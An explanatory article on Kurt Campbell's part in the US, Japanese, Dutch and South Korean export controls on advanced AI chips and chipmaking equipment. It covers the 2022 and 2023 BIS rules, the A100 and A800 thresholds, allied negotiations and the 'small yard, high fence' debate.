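# Kurt Campbell and the allied export controls on advanced chips

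## What did the chip rules do, and where did Campbell fit in?

Kurt Campbell is an American diplomat who held two senior foreign-policy posts under President Joe Biden, in the years when the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It did so through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, released the first set on 7 October 2022 and a second, which closed gaps in the first, on 17 October 2023. The controls depended on allied governments as well as American law, because Japan and the Netherlands supply many of the machines that chip factories need and South Korea supplies much of the memory. Campbell was the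 White House's senior official for the region that includes Japan and South Korea.

The official reason for the controls was military. In the October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. China also pursues "military-civil fusion", a strategy to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. BIS concluded that sellers could no longer tell a harmless buyer from a military one, so it placed controls on ordinary commercial products.

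The aim of US policy had also changed. Three weeks before the rule came out, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a legal summary published for the American Society of International Law, treats that speech as advance notice of the rule.

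### What the October 2022 rule covered

The first target was the processors that companies use in large numbers to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, chiefly graphics processing units, or GPUs. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration at BIS, expressed the computing threshold more simply as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Computers containing such chips needed a licence too. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice meant a ban.

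Chipmaking tools came under two different controls. One was a list of advanced machines that needed a licence for any buyer in China. It had 11 types of equipment on it, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and BIS chose machines that only American firms made. The other control depended on the factory. Any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese plant that made chips beyond these limits:

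- logic chips, which do the computing, with three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, shows how the two controls worked together. Its 14-nanometre plants faced a presumption of denial on all American equipment, according to CSIS. For its 28-nanometre plants, SMIC could still buy general-purpose machines but not the advanced ones on the list. BIS also restricted parts and materials for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking tools.

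The third target was "US persons", meaning US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone physically in the United States. Without a licence, they could no longer ship items to China's advanced chip plants, arrange such shipments or service the machines there, even if the items had no American content. Chip machines need constant maintenance, so this control affected production lines already running. Within months, many American executives and engineers in China's chip industry had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

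BIS made an exception for factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies and would judge licence applications for them case by case. The rule also put separate controls on items for Chinese supercomputers and tightened restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

### How American rules reached foreign goods

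An ordinary export control applies to goods leaving the country, so it would have achieved little here because the GPUs are made outside the United States. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

A Taiwanese company selling a processor made in Taiwan needs a licence from Washington, just as an exporter in California would, if the sale meets three conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American software or technology, or come from a plant in which a major component, such as an essential machine, is itself the product of American technology. Second, the chip must meet the performance thresholds. Third, the seller must know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is going there. Rasser and Wolf (2022) pointed out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*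 that every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so the first condition holds for every advanced GPU in the world.

The de minimis rule, an older and more general provision, covers foreign products based on the value of the American parts and software they contain. The exporter adds up the value of the American parts and software that would themselves need a licence for the country of destination, then divides the total by the price of the whole product. If the share exceeds a set level, normally 25 per cent for China, the product falls under US jurisdiction. For example, a Dutch machine that sells for $100 million would come under this rule if it contained $30 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20 million.

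A manufacturer can escape both provisions by removing the American input. This was unrealistic in 2022 for a chip factory full of American machines, but more plausible for a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker. *The United States Announces Export Controls* identifies toolmakers removing American inputs as a way the whole policy could have failed.

### The A100, the A800 and the 2023 revision

Nvidia, the American market leader in AI processors, had been selling a GPU called the A100 in China. At the end of August 2022, BIS notified Nvidia and its rival AMD of restrictions on their best GPUs, and the October rule turned such restrictions into a general test. The A100 was just above the threshold. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992. At 8 bits the speed doubles to 624 trillion, so the score is the same. The data sheet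 also lists figures twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but those don't count under the rule. The A100's link to other chips, called NVLink, ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia then produced a version for China, the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* gives it computing figures identical to the A100's. Only the link was slower, at 400 gigabytes per second, a figure Nvidia also gives for the workstation model.

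| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 312 | 312 |
| Computing score (operations × bits) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Chip-to-chip link, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| October 2022 test: score of 4,800 and link of 600 | Licence needed | No licence needed under this test |
| October 2023 test: score of 4,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The 2022 rule counted all of a chip's connections together, except those to its memory. Even with the 64 gigabytes per second of a standard PCIe connection added, the A800 stayed well under the limit of 600, so Nvidia broke no law by selling it. The slower link mattered to buyers because training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange results, but it did not reduce the computing power of each chip. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged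 that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore dropped link speed from the test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the parameter, but the new thresholds don't include it and a BIS summary lists it as removed. A score of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under the controls, and the A800 scored 4,992.

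A second threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get around the rules. BIS introduced "performance density", roughly a chip's computing score divided by its area. A chip scoring as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For a band of data-centre chips just below the top tier, sellers had to notify BIS before exporting to China, and the government then had 25 days to object. Chips not meant for data centres remained exempt from the control if they scored under 4,800.

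Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so in the 2023 revision BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other destinations and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. A companion rule issued the same day lengthened the list of controlled chipmaking tools.

### Why the policy needed allies

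A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that a buyer cannot easily go elsewhere. Chipmaking has several, and they lie in different countries. A factory builds a circuit on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, by depositing films of material, projecting a pattern onto them with light, and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research were strong in deposition and etching equipment, and other American firms were strong in equipment that checks the results. CSIS found that US companies were the only or dominant suppliers in some of these categories.

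In lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main machines in 2019. The Dutch firm ASML alone made the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government had stopped licensing exports of those machines to China in 2019. Chinese buyers could still get the next most advanced kind, argon fluoride immersion machines, which could produce chips beyond the limits of the American rule. Japan also led in equipment for making photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern, and excelled in the very pure chemicals and materials that chip factories use.

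South Korea mattered because its companies SK Hynix and Samsung were the main producers of high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips placed beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. An AI processor is of little use without this memory, and the A100 carried 40 or 80 gigabytes of it. Both companies also ran large memory plants in China that depended on American tools. The Commerce Department gave them one-year authorisations to keep buying those tools, and did the same for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. South Korea could therefore lose from the rules themselves, as well as from any request to give up sales.

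The American controls left two openings. The first was substitution, or "backfilling", by foreign suppliers. Rasser and Wolf judged that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could develop replacements for the restricted American machines within months. CSIS was more cautious, estimating that this would take billions of dollars in research, but it pointed out that the controls might make the effort worthwhile by removing American competitors from a large market. It estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The estimates differ on timing, but under either one the policy would soon have failed without allied controls. The second opening was maintenance, since Japanese or Dutch engineers working for non-American companies could still service machines that Americans were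 no longer allowed to service.

The United States went ahead alone after failing to reach agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. White House officials had been discussing limits on equipment with both governments since Biden took office in January 2021. According to Rasser and Wolf, the Dutch government did not accept the American threshold for logic chips, and Japan was more sympathetic but had no incentive to act unless the Netherlands did.

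CSIS gives two reasons for not waiting any longer. First, Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation made the eventual rule weaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same reasoning when companies complained that they had no time to prepare, replying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts. Second, by restricting its own companies first, the United States could show allies that it was not asking them to bear costs it would not bear itself. The risk was considerable, because American firms lost sales at once while their foreign competitors had promised nothing. The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023.

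### Campbell's posts and the division of work

From 20 January 2021 to 12 February 2024, Campbell was Indo-Pacific coordinator on the National Security Council, a post the White House created for him and did not fill again. Both October rules date from his time there. He then served as Deputy Secretary of State, the second-highest position in the State Department, until 20 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still issuing chip rules in his last week as Deputy Secretary, when it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

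Neither post gave Campbell authority over the text of export controls. BIS exercises that authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Both rules listed BIS directors as the contacts for questions, and Kendler presented the first rule to industry. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), her testimony to a House subcommittee, she described how the Defense, Energy and State Departments join BIS in amending the regulations and reviewing licence applications. The same departments sit on the committee that decides who goes on the Entity List.

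The National Security Council's job is to coordinate the departments and settle their disagreements before a policy reaches the president, while the State Department conducts relations with foreign governments. These roles overlapped on chips because White House officials negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and BIS held its own talks with partner countries. A report that "the White House" pressed an ally could therefore refer to Sullivan or his staff as easily as to Campbell. Campbell's regional brief covered Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, where the most important lithography company was based.

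## What did Campbell do to win over Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea?

Days before he joined the White House in January 2021, Campbell described his approach to alliances in a *Foreign Affairs* essay (reposted by the website Annabaa, 2021). He wrote it with Rush Doshi, a China scholar who also went on to work at the National Security Council. Drawing on Henry Kissinger's study of European diplomacy after the Napoleonic Wars, they argued that Asia needed a balance of power, an order that its states accepted as legitimate, and a coalition to defend both against China.

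They recommended "bespoke or ad hoc bodies focused on individual problems" rather than one grand alliance for every purpose, and thought these bodies most urgent in trade, technology, supply chains and standards. Their example was the D-10, a British proposal to join the G7 democracies with Australia, India and South Korea. They warned that partners might not see the need for a coalition until the damage was done, that European leaders worried less about China than its neighbours did, and that China could use its market to divide the partners.

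The essay shows the method Campbell favoured but not a plan for the October 2022 rule, since it does not mention chips or export controls. The later arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands fits that method because it involved a few governments working together on one kind of technology. But those governments controlled the machines, so any American negotiator would have had to start with them.

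### Japan

Campbell came closer to the chip talks with Japan than to those with the Netherlands or South Korea. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in Washington in early January 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japanese official signals that Tokyo will join US in chip ban*. On 13 January, Biden raised the controls with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at the White House.

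Campbell described that meeting on 17 January, at an online event with Koji Tomita, Japan's ambassador to the United States. CSIS's transcript, *A Readout of the U.S.-Japan Leaders' Meeting*, records his answer to an audience question about talks with Japan and the Netherlands. Campbell confirmed that Biden had raised the subject, and said Kishida had replied that he was "studying it carefully" and "would be responding appropriately". Campbell added that experts and governments had discussed the matter extensively, and that the American side thought the consultations "very productive".

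This was an optimistic description of a meeting that had produced no public commitment. A Reuters report in the Malay Mail opened by describing Biden and Kishida's talks on chip controls as "very productive". In the transcript, Campbell applies those words to the consultations in general, and the only reply he attributes to Kishida is a promise to consider the request.

Tomita was more cautious. He agreed that the two governments were heading for close coordination and expected solid progress within weeks. But he called the issue very complicated and said Japan had to work closely with its industry, because any measure that did not make "business sense" would not last.

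At the event, Tomita thanked Campbell for arranging Kishida's visit, and Campbell called such summits "high-wire acts". This suggests that Campbell helped to organise the meeting at which the president made the request. He spoke publicly for the American side afterwards, but did not say that he had negotiated the terms of any control.

The main negotiation followed ten days later, on 27 January 2023, when Japanese and Dutch officials were in Washington for talks. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported a statement by the White House spokesman John Kirby that Sullivan, the national security adviser, was leading the talks. It also cited a person familiar with the agreement who said that both countries had accepted it. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023) dated the agreement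 to the same day. Neither article mentions Campbell. Sullivan had said in December 2022 that the United States was consulting both countries, according to ThePrint's *U.S. consulted with Japan, Netherlands on chip curbs to China*.

The three governments announced nothing. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to settle. CSIS's sources did confirm that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American tools it could no longer buy.

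Japan made its part public on 31 March 2023, when Nishimura announced a plan to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the country's export controls. The final rule came out on 23 May and took effect on 23 July. Deposition equipment was the largest group, with 11 items, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. Lithography accounted for four, cleaning and etching for three each, and heat treatment and inspection for one each.

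The rule applies to every destination and does not name China, but it can still affect China more than Japan's closest partners. According to *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), a transcript from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), exporters cannot use general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for about 160 countries, including China. Each sale to these countries needs its own approval. Nishimura insisted that this was a control and not a ban, and that Japan would allow exports that carried no risk of military use.

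He also denied that Japan was following Washington, saying that the Japanese measure differed in content from the October 2022 rule and was "not intended to keep step with" it. In the same answer, he said he had personally exchanged opinions with the United States and the Netherlands. Both statements can be true, because Japan wrote its own list under its own law after months of American requests.

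### The Netherlands

The first Trump administration had already campaigned for the Dutch to stop ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the Dutch have refused to allow those shipments since 2019. Biden's officials wanted the Dutch to also block the next most advanced machines, the immersion systems that use deep ultraviolet light.

The Taipei Times (2022) reported in November that Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, would travel to the Netherlands that month. Techzine's *US enters talks with the Netherlands on Chinese export bans* described plans for another visit, by Chhabra and Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary.

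The Dutch government resisted in public. On 15 January 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said on television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American restrictions and was consulting European and Asian allies. But according to the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*, she also thought Washington had "justified worries" about relying on Asia for advanced chips and about their military use.

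Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House two days later. The official statement afterwards said only that he and Biden had discussed secure supply chains and critical technologies. Asked about the talks the following week, Rutte said the material was so sensitive his government would communicate about it in a "very limited way". The talks under Sullivan began within days.

None of these accounts places Campbell in the Dutch negotiations. They credit Sullivan, Chhabra, Estevez, Graves and Biden. At the event on 17 January, the day of Rutte's visit, Campbell referred to discussions "between each of these governments", but this does not show that he took part in them.

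Schreinemacher announced the Dutch rule in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. Like the Japanese rule, it did not formally single out any country.

| | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| Final text published | 23 May 2023 | 30 June 2023 |
| In force | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Equipment | 23 types, in six groups | Advanced immersion lithography and deposition tools, among others |
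| China named | No | No |

The rule required ASML to get a Dutch licence to export the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and all later immersion machines, according to the company's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence covering two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

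The Dutch rule did not at first cover two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, and ASML had to apply to Washington for licences to ship them. The Netherlands brought them under its own system on 7 September 2024. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML welcomed the change as a way to harmonise licensing. The change extended the Dutch controls but also returned decisions about a Dutch company's machines to The Hague. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced that it would tighten the controls further from 1 April.

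In April 2024, after Campbell had become Deputy Secretary of State, Fortune (2024) reported that Washington was also urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers already owned. Estevez was again the official it named in the American delegation.

### South Korea

Washington mainly wanted Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling machines. South Korea's largest chip companies bought such machines and used them in China. According to Asia Business Daily, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash at a former Intel factory in Dalian, and packages chips in Chongqing. These plants, like Samsung's, needed American tools, so both companies depended on exemptions that Washington could grant or withdraw.

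The first exemption, in October 2022, lasted one year. In February 2023 Estevez said the next arrangement would probably cap the level of technology the companies could reach in China, and that the United States did not want to harm allied companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Fear End of China Semiconductor Equipment Regulation Exemption*. That September, Graves told a forum in Seoul that Washington would "do everything" to let Korean chipmakers continue their business in China, as The Korea Times (2023) reported.

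The Commerce Department then made both companies "validated end users", a status that let their Chinese plants receive approved American tools without separate licences. The status had no fixed end date, but on 29 August 2025, seven months after Campbell left office, the department decided under a new administration to end it. Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers' exports* records that both companies' share prices fell. The status expired on 31 December 2025, and Washington replaced it with annual approvals, granting both companies one for 2026, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard.

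The annual system allows some modernisation. In October 2026, Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов*, citing Reuters, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, and that Samsung said it was working closely with Washington.

It also leaves room for new disputes. SK Hynix wants to install more American equipment in Dalian and use the income from higher output to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. The Commerce Department has been reluctant to approve the equipment because it could expand or upgrade the Chinese plant. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, sees a conflict between two American aims, since the restrictions on China impose costs on a company whose investment the United States wants. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs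 on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, notes that an American tax incentive for the project has a year-end deadline.

#### The Micron dispute

In 2023 the United States also asked South Korea to help protect Micron, an American memory maker that competes with Samsung and SK Hynix. In March of that year, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's products. If China banned them, the Korean companies could expect to gain Micron's customers.

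In April 2023, as President Yoon Suk Yeol prepared to leave for Washington, the Financial Times reported that the US had asked Seoul to encourage Samsung and SK Hynix not to boost chip output. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the talks. Both companies said they had not been informed of such a request, according to KED Global's *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers*. Baek (2023) reported in *Samsung, SK in dilemma over US pressure not to boost chip output* that industry experts wanted the Korean government to resist. In May, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products.

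Unlike the export controls, this request concerned ordinary memory chips, which Korean companies could legally sell. Its purpose was to ensure that China could not punish an American supplier without being harmed itself. The request made sense for the coalition as a whole, but Korean companies would have had to give up sales they could otherwise have made.

#### The 2024 requests and Campbell's part

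In April 2024 the United States was pressing South Korea to adopt tighter controls on chip technology for China. Fortune (2024), carrying a Bloomberg report, described this as adding to a wider campaign to make allies limit repairs, spare parts and chip chemicals. Later that month, Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea, Japan, and Netherlands to Ban Employment* reported that Washington also wanted the three countries to bar their engineers from working at advanced Chinese chip factories. The October 2022 rule had already placed a similar restriction on Americans.

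On 2 December 2024, BIS extended its own rules to high-bandwidth memory, including chips made in South Korea, so the restriction applied whether or not Seoul adopted one itself.

Campbell's part in this is hard to establish. The American officials quoted on the exemptions, Estevez and Graves, both came from the Commerce Department. Reports of the Micron request and the 2024 requests to Seoul mostly refer to "the United States" or "Washington", which could include him. He was prominent in the wider diplomacy with Seoul and Tokyo. Brookings' *The US-Japan-Republic of Korea trilateral summit* (2023) lists him as a speaker on 16 August 2023, two days before Biden met Kishida and Yoon at Camp David. As Deputy Secretary, he met the Japanese and South Korean vice foreign ministers together in May and October 2024. He could have pressed for chip controls at those meetings, but whether he did is unclear.

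### What the allies objected to, and how Washington answered

All three countries worried about losing sales. China bought around 30 per cent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment and accounted for 14 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese also feared foreign competitors would take any business they gave up. With less income, they could eventually lose their technical lead.

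Washington answered that all the countries would restrict sales together. American companies had already given up sales in October 2022, and the January understanding kept each country's toolmakers from profiting from the others' restraint. The rules' narrow scope also helped. ASML said in March 2023 that it expected no material effect on its financial outlook, and Nishimura called the overall impact on Japanese companies limited. CSIS suggested that subsidised new factories outside China might make up for the lost orders, but said this would take several strokes of luck.

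The exemptions won over South Korea. They protected existing factories well for three years, but they were a weaker assurance than the one Japan and the Netherlands received, because they depended on the goodwill of each American administration.

Samantha Howell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in remarks published by CNAS (2023) that Seoul particularly feared Chinese retaliation. China was South Korea's largest trading partner and could penalise Korean factories on its own territory. With Japan and the Netherlands, the administration responded to this risk by keeping the January understanding secret. CSIS attributes the secrecy to the hope that China would be less inclined to retaliate, and thinks that respecting this wish helped the United States to reach agreement at all. The neutral wording of the two rules served the same purpose, but on the day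 Japan issued its final rule, China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls and demanded its withdrawal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023).

The legal objection was most serious for the Dutch. Countries normally coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on a common list of sensitive goods. The list covered lithography machines with a light source below 193 nanometres. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they fell outside both that limit and a second one based on the smallest feature a machine could print. Changing the list required consensus, and Russia, a member, was blocking changes. EU-wide controls needed the consent of every member state.

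Article 4 of the EU's export control regulation lets a single country require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. CSIS saw this as a possible legal basis for Dutch controls. It thought American officials stressed China's nuclear and missile programmes partly to remind the Dutch that they could act without a vote in parliament or in Brussels.

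The Dutch rule was a ministerial order, which Schreinemacher justified on broader grounds of national security and advanced military applications. Japan used one too, amending an order under an existing trade law, and Nishimura said his government would try to add the new items to the Wassenaar list. Schreinemacher had told parliament in March 2023 that any additional restrictions should be multilateral, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer* (2023). The Dutch expansions of 2024 and 2025 were both national measures.

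## How did Campbell defend the controls, and was the yard small?

Campbell defended the chip controls as a narrow exception to open trade with China. The Biden administration called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that the United States would restrict only a few technologies (the small yard) but restrict them strictly (the high fence).

The phrase was in use before Campbell adopted it, and others credited it to Jake Sullivan. In the panel transcript *The China Challenge* (Aspen Security Forum), the moderator calls it Sullivan's strategy while questioning another official who promoted it. Sullivan was still defending it in October 2024, when he said that the fence was high for a narrow set of sensitive technologies. For broader commerce, he said, "the yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

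### What Campbell said in office

Campbell discussed the controls in a 2023 interview, ChinaTalk's *Kurt Campbell on Grand Strategy*, about a year after Sullivan's speech on keeping as large a lead as possible. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, asked whether that was still the policy. Campbell agreed that it was, but talked mostly about investing at home and keeping a competitive edge "where possible". He said the core elements of national power include the ability to set standards, create market share and innovate.

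Schneider then asked whether controls that were too tight or too loose were scarier. Campbell disliked the choice but said he "would probably be more worried about too loose". Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had just announced a seven-nanometre chip, which Schneider took to be more advanced than the October 2022 rule was meant to allow. When asked how he would define success, Campbell said it differed between technologies and gave no measure for chips. He said the purpose was to keep some American inventions from "animating certain military and security capabilities in China".

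Campbell said that stopping the spread of such technology would be challenging "under the best of circumstances", and that there were "active debates" about how well the limits worked. He thought the most important steps were "about running faster", by which he meant investment in the United States.

Campbell said little about export controls when he sought Senate confirmation as Deputy Secretary of State. Campbell (2023), in *Opening Statement of Dr. Kurt Campbell*, listed "the evolution of emerging technologies" among the world's challenges but did not mention the controls. The exchanges reported in the South China Morning Post's *Senator peppers US State Department nominee Kurt Campbell with questions about China* were about military talks with Beijing, the war in Ukraine and the law of the sea.

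Campbell discussed the restrictions on 9 April 2024, at an event recorded in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *CHINA Town Hall 2024 Transcript* (2024). The host, Stephen Orlins, had recently met President Xi Jinping and passed on Xi's complaint about the "over-securitization" of relations. Orlins said that cranes, chips, electric vehicles and batteries had all become matters of national security. Campbell answered that Washington had to explain what it meant by "high walls or high fences and small yards". He said the restrictions fell mostly on "AI, chips, and the like", and that the concern was "dual-use capabilities", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses.

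But Campbell also pointed out that China shuts out American social media companies, and he warned that its surplus factory capacity could flood world markets, as he said its steel had ten years earlier. These complaints about unfair competition made it harder to present American policy as purely a matter of security.

Orlins then asked whether the two governments could negotiate "whitelists" of goods and investments that would be safe from restriction. Such lists would have marked the edge of the yard. Campbell replied that officials had privately given companies warning signals and had indicated areas they considered unexceptional. This may have helped companies in contact with those officials, but it gave Beijing no limit that it could hold Washington to.

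On 30 July 2024 Campbell testified at a hearing that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *Strategic Competition with the PRC* (2025). He told Senator Todd Young that the "strategic high ground" the United States had to keep was in technology. He told Senator Marco Rubio that he was wary of comparisons with the Cold War because the American and Soviet economies had not been linked. Very few countries, he said, were more interdependent than the United States and China, or more uncomfortable about it. He said one of the biggest challenges was "how do you take steps that then do not hurt your own economy".

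At the same hearing, Senator Chris Murphy asked about Gulf states that dealt with both Washington and Beijing. Campbell said the United States often told countries that it did not ask them to choose. But when it was offering its technology or a commitment to defend them, he said, "I am afraid it is a binary choice". He was referring to governments such as Saudi Arabia's, which wanted American technology and protection, not to Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea.

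Campbell used his strongest language before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 18 September 2024. According to AFP's *China the top challenge in US history* (2024), he said "the Cold War pales in comparison to the multifaceted challenges that China presents". He also asked for patience with Europe. Its governments had just been through the shock of cutting Russian energy imports, and acting against China as well could feel like a "one-two punch".

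The committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, pressed Campbell on export rules that McCaul thought were too strict towards allies. AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom, was supposed to make it easier to share defence technology. McCaul complained in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Great Power Competition* (2024) that the administration had delivered the necessary exemption four months late and still excluded a long list of technologies. Campbell promised to take these concerns back to the State Department, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Will Consider Expanding AUKUS Exemptions, Official Says* (2024).

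The hearing may also have covered gaps in the chip controls. Citizen Portal's *Biden administration faces tough questions on China strategy* (2024) reports that Campbell discussed loopholes that Chinese companies exploited and favoured stricter rules on AI and chips. This is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary, which attributes to Campbell some points that sound more like criticism from his questioners.

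### The argument and a hard case

Taken together, the statements by Campbell and Sullivan rest on three premises:

1. A few technologies do much to decide military power.
2. Governments can restrict those technologies without disrupting ordinary trade.
3. Allies will accept narrow restrictions more readily than broad ones.

Campbell talked mostly about the military importance of technology. He said less about why allies would prefer narrow limits, although he told Orlins that Asian governments wanted relations between Washington and Beijing to be neither too hot nor too cold. Some countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, feared becoming "a pawn in a larger global competition". The events of 2023 are more direct evidence that allies would prefer narrow limits, since ASML and the Japanese trade minister could both say that the new rules would do little damage to business.

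The claim that controls can be kept apart from ordinary trade is the most doubtful of the three. A Chinese online retailer might want advanced GPUs to train a model that recommends products. That is ordinary commerce, but the same chips could help design a missile. BIS had concluded that sellers could not reliably screen buyers, so it based its decisions on the chip and would refuse both the retailer and the missile designer.

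Campbell's account of dual-use technology can likewise explain why a product is inside the yard, but not where the yard ends. At the town hall he described the targets as capabilities that "potentially could have security uses". An advanced GPU clearly fits that description, but so do many weaker chips and a great deal of other equipment. For AI chips, BIS drew the boundary with performance thresholds, which it could revise and did in 2023. It also exempted many chips not meant for data centres, so it was making some effort to leave commercial sales alone.

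Campbell would rather have controls that are too tight than too loose, and that preference is one way to defend refusing the retailer. If a mistaken approval could strengthen China's military for years while a mistaken refusal loses one sale, it makes sense to refuse when in doubt. But the same reasoning applies to every doubtful product, so it tends to enlarge the yard.

Outside China, the administration was willing to take more risk. Microsoft was working with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Senator James Risch asked in writing how the two governments would protect American technology from China. Campbell answered that the United States had discussed the necessary steps with the Emirates, including G42, and had developed its export controls to reduce the risk of diversion. He also said Washington had an interest in bringing countries "into the U.S. tech ecosystem". A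 commercial buyer in the Gulf could hope to obtain a chip on conditions, while a buyer in China faced a presumption of denial for the same chip, because Washington trusted the Gulf buyer and its government more.

### Did the yard stay small?

The chip rules expanded between 2022 and 2024. Some changes, such as the control on the A800, only closed gaps in the original limits. Others extended the rules to more destinations in 2023 and to high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

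A conflict between the administration's aims helps explain this. In a commentary also published in *The New York Times*, CNAS (2024) described the policy as an attempt to keep the largest possible lead over China "without severing all meaningful economic links". A small yard helps preserve those links but may not preserve the largest possible lead, because a government that wants that lead has a reason to add restrictions whenever China catches up in one technology or a new one becomes important. Campbell endorsed both aims but did not say which should take priority.

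The CNAS commentary credited Biden's officials with being reluctant to use their new tools broadly. It expected the incoming Trump administration to use them "at full force" and concluded, "So much for that manicured small yard." On this view, the size of the yard depended on officials' restraint, because the same tools allowed much broader controls.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* that the American idea of national security came to cover "essentially entire supply chains" for semiconductors, medicines, wind turbines, electric vehicles and batteries. He also blames the chip controls for provoking China to restrict critical minerals. On 4 April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets, which arms manufacturers and many other industries need.

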